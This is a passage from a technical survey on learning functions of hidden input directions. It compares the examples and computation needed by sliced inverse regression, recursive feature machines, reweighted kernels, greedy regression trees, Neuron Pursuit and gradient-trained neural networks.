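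The order of the steps can involve a trade-off between data and time. Suppose the label is a noisy product of the signs of four directions with a small probability p, and otherwise a noisy product of the signs of eight directions, and the two products share two directions. The longer product carries a stronger signal because it determines most labels, but finding eight directions at once takes more computation. If p = d^(−3/2), there are two good procedures:

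| First step | Examples | Running time | Examples, d = 100 | Running time, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the eight directions | d⁴ | d⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Find the four directions | d⁵ | d⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |

Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz show that the first procedure matches the low-degree lower bound on examples, and the second matches the query lower bound on time, up to logarithmic factors. Gaussian single-index models have no such trade-off, since one algorithm is optimal in both examples and time.

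For most common functions of several directions, about d examples are enough to find all the directions efficiently. Spectral algorithms achieved this first. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent one layer at a time. The target functions are polynomials of a fixed number of directions, and the network learns them from about d examples in about d² time, up to factors smaller than any fixed positive power of d.

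Near the start of training, each neuron behaves like a quadratic function. A gradient step then multiplies its weights by nearly the same matrix every time, so the components along the hidden directions grow faster than the rest. For example, suppose a step multiplies the component along the strongest hidden direction by 2, along a weaker hidden direction by 1.6 and along everything else by 1. With d = 1000 and equal components at the start, the sizes relative to the strongest direction are:

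| Steps | Weaker hidden direction | All irrelevant directions together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | practically 0 |

The noise is too high after 5 steps, and the neurons have lost the weaker direction after 50. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the first layer at an intermediate point and then fit the output weights. The number of steps has to grow with d, so this effect does not appear in analyses of a fixed number of steps.

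The theorem requires every hidden direction to be visible from the start, after the loss function has transformed the label, so it excludes targets where some directions become visible only after the network has found others. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether their result extends to these targets. Around the same time, Montanari and Wang study standard gradient descent without separate stages. They find the exact multiple of d at which the network starts to detect its first hard direction, but they don't prove that it goes on to find the others.

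### What noise does to the constants

A rate proportional to d can still hide a very large constant. Defilippis and colleagues study single-index models with an even function g and labels

y = √λ·g(t) + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and λ is small. Their *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest power for which the average of g(t)^β·(t² − 1) isn't zero. It is 1 for t² − 1 and 2 for t⁴ − 6t² + 3. All polynomials of degree below 20 have β at most 2, and it takes careful construction to get larger values.

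With unlimited computation, about d/λ examples are enough to detect u. Approximate message passing, the best known type of iterative algorithm for this problem, needs about d/λ^β. For λ = 0.01 and β = 2, that is 10,000d examples instead of 100d. When the label doesn't correlate with t² − 1, an algorithm has to extract g(t)^β from the noisy label. This signal has a strength of only λ^(β/2), and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that strength.

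The same exponent applies even with little noise if the target is a sum of p neurons along different directions, divided by √p. When an algorithm estimates one direction, the other neurons act as noise, so 1/p replaces λ. Telling the directions apart takes about pd examples with unlimited computation, and about p^β·d with approximate message passing if g is even. For 100 neurons and β = 2, that is again 100d compared with 10,000d. Defilippis and colleagues derive these rates for large p and much larger d.

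## Does the advantage need a neural network?

Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ on 1,000 random signs, and we don't know which three inputs matter. By the dimension argument, a linear method needs about 100 million examples to get its error below a tenth of the target's squared norm. But with 200 examples, we can compute the average of the label times each input. This average is about 1 for the three relevant inputs, and the largest of the other 997 averages is usually around 0.5 in size. If we keep the three inputs with the largest averages and record the label for each of their eight sign combinations, we recover the target exactly without a neural network.

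The shortcut works because it uses the labels to choose which inputs to keep. The dimension argument assumes a function space that doesn't depend on the labels, and the convex-hull argument assumes predictions that are linear in the labels. The shortcut violates both assumptions. Neither assumption concerns neural networks, so any method that adapts its features to the labels might avoid the bounds.

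### Finding directions without a network

Statisticians have looked for hidden directions in this way for decades. Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li proposed in 1991, has three steps:

1. Sort the examples by label and cut them into slices of equal size.
2. Average the inputs within each slice.
3. Average the matrices x̄x̄ᵀ over the slices, where x̄ is a slice's mean input, and take the leading eigenvectors.

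With Gaussian inputs, the label carries no information about directions perpendicular to the hidden ones. Input components along those directions therefore average out within each slice, leaving an average that lies in the hidden subspace. The earlier calculation for t³ − 3t, which averaged the inputs with the most extreme labels, was a version of this method with two slices.

The method fails on y = |t| because the inputs in every slice are symmetric around zero. A related method, sliced average variance estimation, measures how the inputs spread within each slice, which reveals the direction. The first method needs the generative exponent from the previous section to be 1, while the second can handle an exponent of 2. The spectral algorithms that match the lower bounds can handle higher exponents.

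According to *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017), sliced inverse regression finds the subspace only if the number of examples grows faster than d. A version that selects inputs first can find it with about k log d examples if there is one hidden direction that uses only k inputs, with weights of equal size. For d = 1000 and k = 10, that is about 70 examples, ignoring constants.

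Projection pursuit regression, which dates from around 1980, also fits the function. It looks for the direction along which a smooth curve best explains the residuals, adds that curve to the model and repeats. The procedure is like the Frank–Wolfe method with a freely chosen activation, and finding the best direction is hard for the same reasons.

A third approach uses the gradient of f. If f(x) = g(Lx), the gradient at any point is a combination of the rows of L. The average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs, called the *average gradient outer product*, is therefore zero in every direction that doesn't affect f. We don't know f, and estimating its gradient accurately is usually no easier than estimating f. But recent work on kernels shows that a rough estimate of the gradient can be enough.

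### Kernels that reweight their inputs

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, combined kernel regression with the gradient outer product in an iterative method called the *recursive feature machine*. Its kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_M), where ‖v‖_M² = vᵀMv and M starts as the identity matrix. Each round fits a kernel regression to the data and then replaces M with the average gradient outer product of the fitted function. The kernel then gives more weight to differences between inputs along directions in which the prediction changes quickly.

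The idea came from trained networks. Across 121 classification tasks, the matrix WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, had a median correlation above 0.85 with the average outer product of the network's gradient with respect to that layer's input. The proof that the two matrices are proportional covers only special cases.

On those 121 tasks, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.4 percent accuracy, compared with 82.0 for random forests and 79.4 for neural networks. It took 40 minutes, while the networks took five hours. But the Laplace kernel, which doesn't learn features, reached 83.8 percent, so most of the lead over networks came from the kernel, and feature learning added 1.6 points.

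Feature learning had a much larger effect on 553 photographs of trucks and airplanes in which a small star in the corner revealed the class. Training accuracy was 100 percent from the first round, but test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 percent as M concentrated on the star. In networks, this late improvement is called grokking. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reproduces it with recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic.

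Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, analyse a simpler version that stretches single inputs instead of arbitrary directions:

1. Give every input a weight w_i of 1.
2. Draw n fresh examples, multiply input i by √w_i, and fit kernel ridge regression.
3. Set w_i to the average of (∂f/∂x_i)² over the training inputs, plus a small constant ε.
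4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to d, and return to step 2.

Each fit is a linear method, because its weights come from earlier examples. The whole procedure is nonlinear, because the labels from one round affect the kernel of the next. From the second round on, the kernel isn't rotation-invariant, so the theorem that limits rotation-invariant kernels to low-degree polynomials doesn't apply.

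Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with d = 1000, and the first fit learns only x₁ + x₂. If ε = 0.001, the new weights are about 334 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.33 for every other input. By the rule of thumb from the spiked covariates model, learning x₁x₂x₃ takes about 1000³ examples divided by the product of its three weights, which is 27,000 instead of a billion. Once the kernel has learned this term, the weight of x₃ rises too, which makes it feasible to learn x₁x₂x₃x₄. The first fit has no slope in x₃, so the weight of x₃ initially comes only from ε. If ε is a millionth, the same calculation gives 8 million examples, and if ε is zero, the algorithm can never recover x₃.

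The theorem applies when the inputs are random signs and the target is a polynomial that depends on a fixed number of them, or on a number that grows like a small power of d. With somewhat more than d^(leap − 1/2) examples per round, a number of rounds that doesn't depend on d is enough for the error to go to zero as d grows. The theorem also holds for symmetric targets such as z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, which the theorem for networks in the mean-field regime excludes.

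We can roughly derive the exponent for a product of three signs, whose leap is 3. With n examples, where n is far less than d³, the first fit captures only about n/d³ of the product, so its mean squared slope is about (n/d³)² along a relevant input. Along an irrelevant input it is about 1/d. The relevant inputs therefore have larger slopes once n exceeds about d^2.5, although the fit's predictions are still almost useless at that point.

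Compared with the conjectured rate for gradient descent on a two-layer network, the reweighted kernel needs √d times fewer examples at leap 1 and √d times more at larger leaps. It did better in experiments than this comparison suggests. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the best of several networks, with two to six layers, trained by a standard variant of gradient descent. The kernel had lower error on leap-1 targets with 200 and 500 sign inputs, and on x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 100 inputs, where the leap is 2. The two did about equally well on targets computed from 200 random pixels of CIFAR-10 images. The networks were trained on 2n examples, while the kernel used n fresh ones in each of up to ten rounds, so it may have used more data in total.

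For hidden directions, the full matrix M replaces the weights. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a single kernel fit can reveal the hidden subspace with far fewer examples than it needs to predict well. Their example is y = t + (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24, where t is a projection of d = 100 inputs on one direction. Predicting y with a kernel takes on the order of 100⁴ examples, or 100 million. With somewhat more than d examples, the fit learns only the linear half of the target, but its slopes already point along the hidden direction.

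In general, somewhat more than d^p examples are enough if the part of the target of degree at most p involves every hidden direction. The proof assumes that the inputs are random signs and that the hidden directions spread over many inputs, though the method also worked with Gaussian inputs and sparse directions in simulations. The proof shows that one update of M stretches the hidden directions relative to the rest. The simulations support the conjecture that the next fit then predicts well.

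*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that in every round of a linear version of the algorithm, M stays within about √(d/n) of the value it would have with unlimited data.

### Models that grow piece by piece

A regression tree splits the training examples into groups by the values of their inputs, such as whether x₇ is +1, and predicts the average label of the group that a new example falls into. The standard greedy algorithm splits each group on the input that correlates best with the label within that group. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) shows that, when the inputs are d random signs and the target depends on P of them, such trees depend on the merged-staircase property even more strongly than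 networks do. If the target has the property and its coefficients are generic, about 2^P log d examples are enough. For P = 4 and d = 1000, that is about 110, ignoring constants. Without the property, the tree needs a number of examples exponential in d.

The simplest hard case for a tree is x₁x₂. No input correlates with the label until the tree has split on x₁ or x₂, so the tree splits on irrelevant inputs at random and runs out of data. A linear method learns the same function from about d² examples, so adapting to the labels can increase the number of examples needed. Nearly hard targets also need more examples. For αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with α = 0.01, the tree needs at least on the order of 1/α² = 10,000 examples. Random forests have the same weakness when the target lacks the property.

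*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) presents an algorithm that grows a neural network instead. It starts with one neuron in each layer and trains this network by gradient descent. It then searches every hidden layer, from several random starting points, for the new neuron whose effect on the output would correlate best with the residuals. It adds the best candidate with tiny weights, trains all the weights again by gradient descent, and repeats. This resembles the Frank–Wolfe method, except that training keeps changing the existing neurons.

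The design imitates gradient descent from very small weights, which tends to stall near a series of saddle points, with a few more neurons becoming active each time. In one case with 20 random signs as input and 500 examples, two rounds were enough to recover the target ((2x₁ + x₃)₊ − (x₃ − x₂)₊)₊.

Kumar and Haupt compared the algorithm with ordinary gradient descent on networks with 50 neurons per layer, using 50 inputs and averaging over 20 runs:

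| Target | Inputs | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer ReLU network with 3 hidden neurons | Sphere | Neuron Pursuit |
| Sum of three such networks | Sphere | Gradient descent |
| x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Random signs | Neuron Pursuit, slightly |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Random signs | About equal |
| max(2x₁, x₂) | Gaussian | Neuron Pursuit, slightly |
| Combination of three maxima | Gaussian | Equal or gradient descent, slightly |

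With 1,600 examples, Neuron Pursuit often failed to fit the data within 31 rounds on x₁x₂x₃x₄ and on the combination of maxima, although it succeeded with both fewer and more examples. There is no theorem on how many examples it needs. Kumar and Haupt prove only that adding a neuron lowers the training loss if its correlation with the residuals is positive, and the proof does not cover the ReLU in later rounds. The search for each new neuron can also miss the best one.

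### Samples, time and assumptions

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except where a logarithm is the whole dependence on d.

| Method | Examples | Computation | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | 2^P log d with the merged-staircase property, exponential in d without it | nd per level of the tree | Random signs, P relevant inputs, generic coefficients |
| Sliced inverse regression | d, or k log d for one direction with k inputs | nd | Gaussian inputs, and labels that shift the average along every hidden direction |
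| Reweighted kernel, coordinates | d^(leap − 1/2) | n³ per round | Random signs, polynomials of a few inputs |
| Gradients of one kernel fit | Slightly more than d^p | n³ | Random signs, all directions visible up to degree p; finds only the directions |
| Neuron Pursuit | Unknown | A search and a full training run per neuron | Only a decrease in training loss |
| Two-layer network, one-pass gradient descent | d^max(leap − 1, 1) | d^max(leap, 2) per neuron | Partly a conjecture; proofs for leap 1 on random signs and some Gaussian targets |

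The kernel methods are fast when the leap is 1, because they then need few examples. For a product of three signs out of 1,000, they need about 32 million examples, and the table of similarities between examples would have 10¹⁵ entries, or about eight million gigabytes. A network is conjectured to need about a million examples.

### What gradient-trained networks still offer

Networks handle targets without intermediate terms better than greedy trees do. They can learn x₁x₂ from about d examples, and Tan and colleagues point out that this proves a gap between the two methods, since their lower bound for trees holds even without noise in the labels. The advantage over reweighted kernels at leap 2 and above is less certain. It rests on comparing two rates, and constants can easily outweigh the predicted factor of √d, which is only 10 with 100 inputs.

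Gradient descent also did better than Neuron Pursuit on the sum of three networks, the largest of the targets on the sphere. Kumar and Haupt suspect that this is because the two methods leave saddle points differently. When gradient descent reaches a saddle point, earlier training has already shaped the directions of the small weights, while Neuron Pursuit starts its search from random directions.

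*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) reports that recursive feature machines also fall behind neural networks on mathematical tasks when part of the data is corrupted. It proposes a modified algorithm to close the gap.

These kernel methods are most clearly limited by their lack of depth. Reweighting can stretch only directions in the input space, so it doesn't help when the target depends on all of them equally. Let h be the sum of x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and so on over 500 pairs of signs, divided by √500, and let the target be h + h². Even if we knew the target exactly, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its average gradient outer product would differ by only about 7 percent, so the kernel would barely change, and learning the h² part would still take on the order of d⁴ examples. A network with a second hidden layer can compute h first and then only has to learn a function of one variable. The theorems for three-layer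 networks mentioned earlier show that about d² examples are enough for functions of a single quadratic form, though they make further assumptions about the function and the inputs.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for a family of hierarchical targets. A fixed kernel needs about d^(2q) examples before its error falls, as many as it takes to learn polynomials of degree 2q. The paper argues that recursive feature machines face a corresponding limit, and that the same mechanism probably constrains a deep version that reweights the features of every layer.
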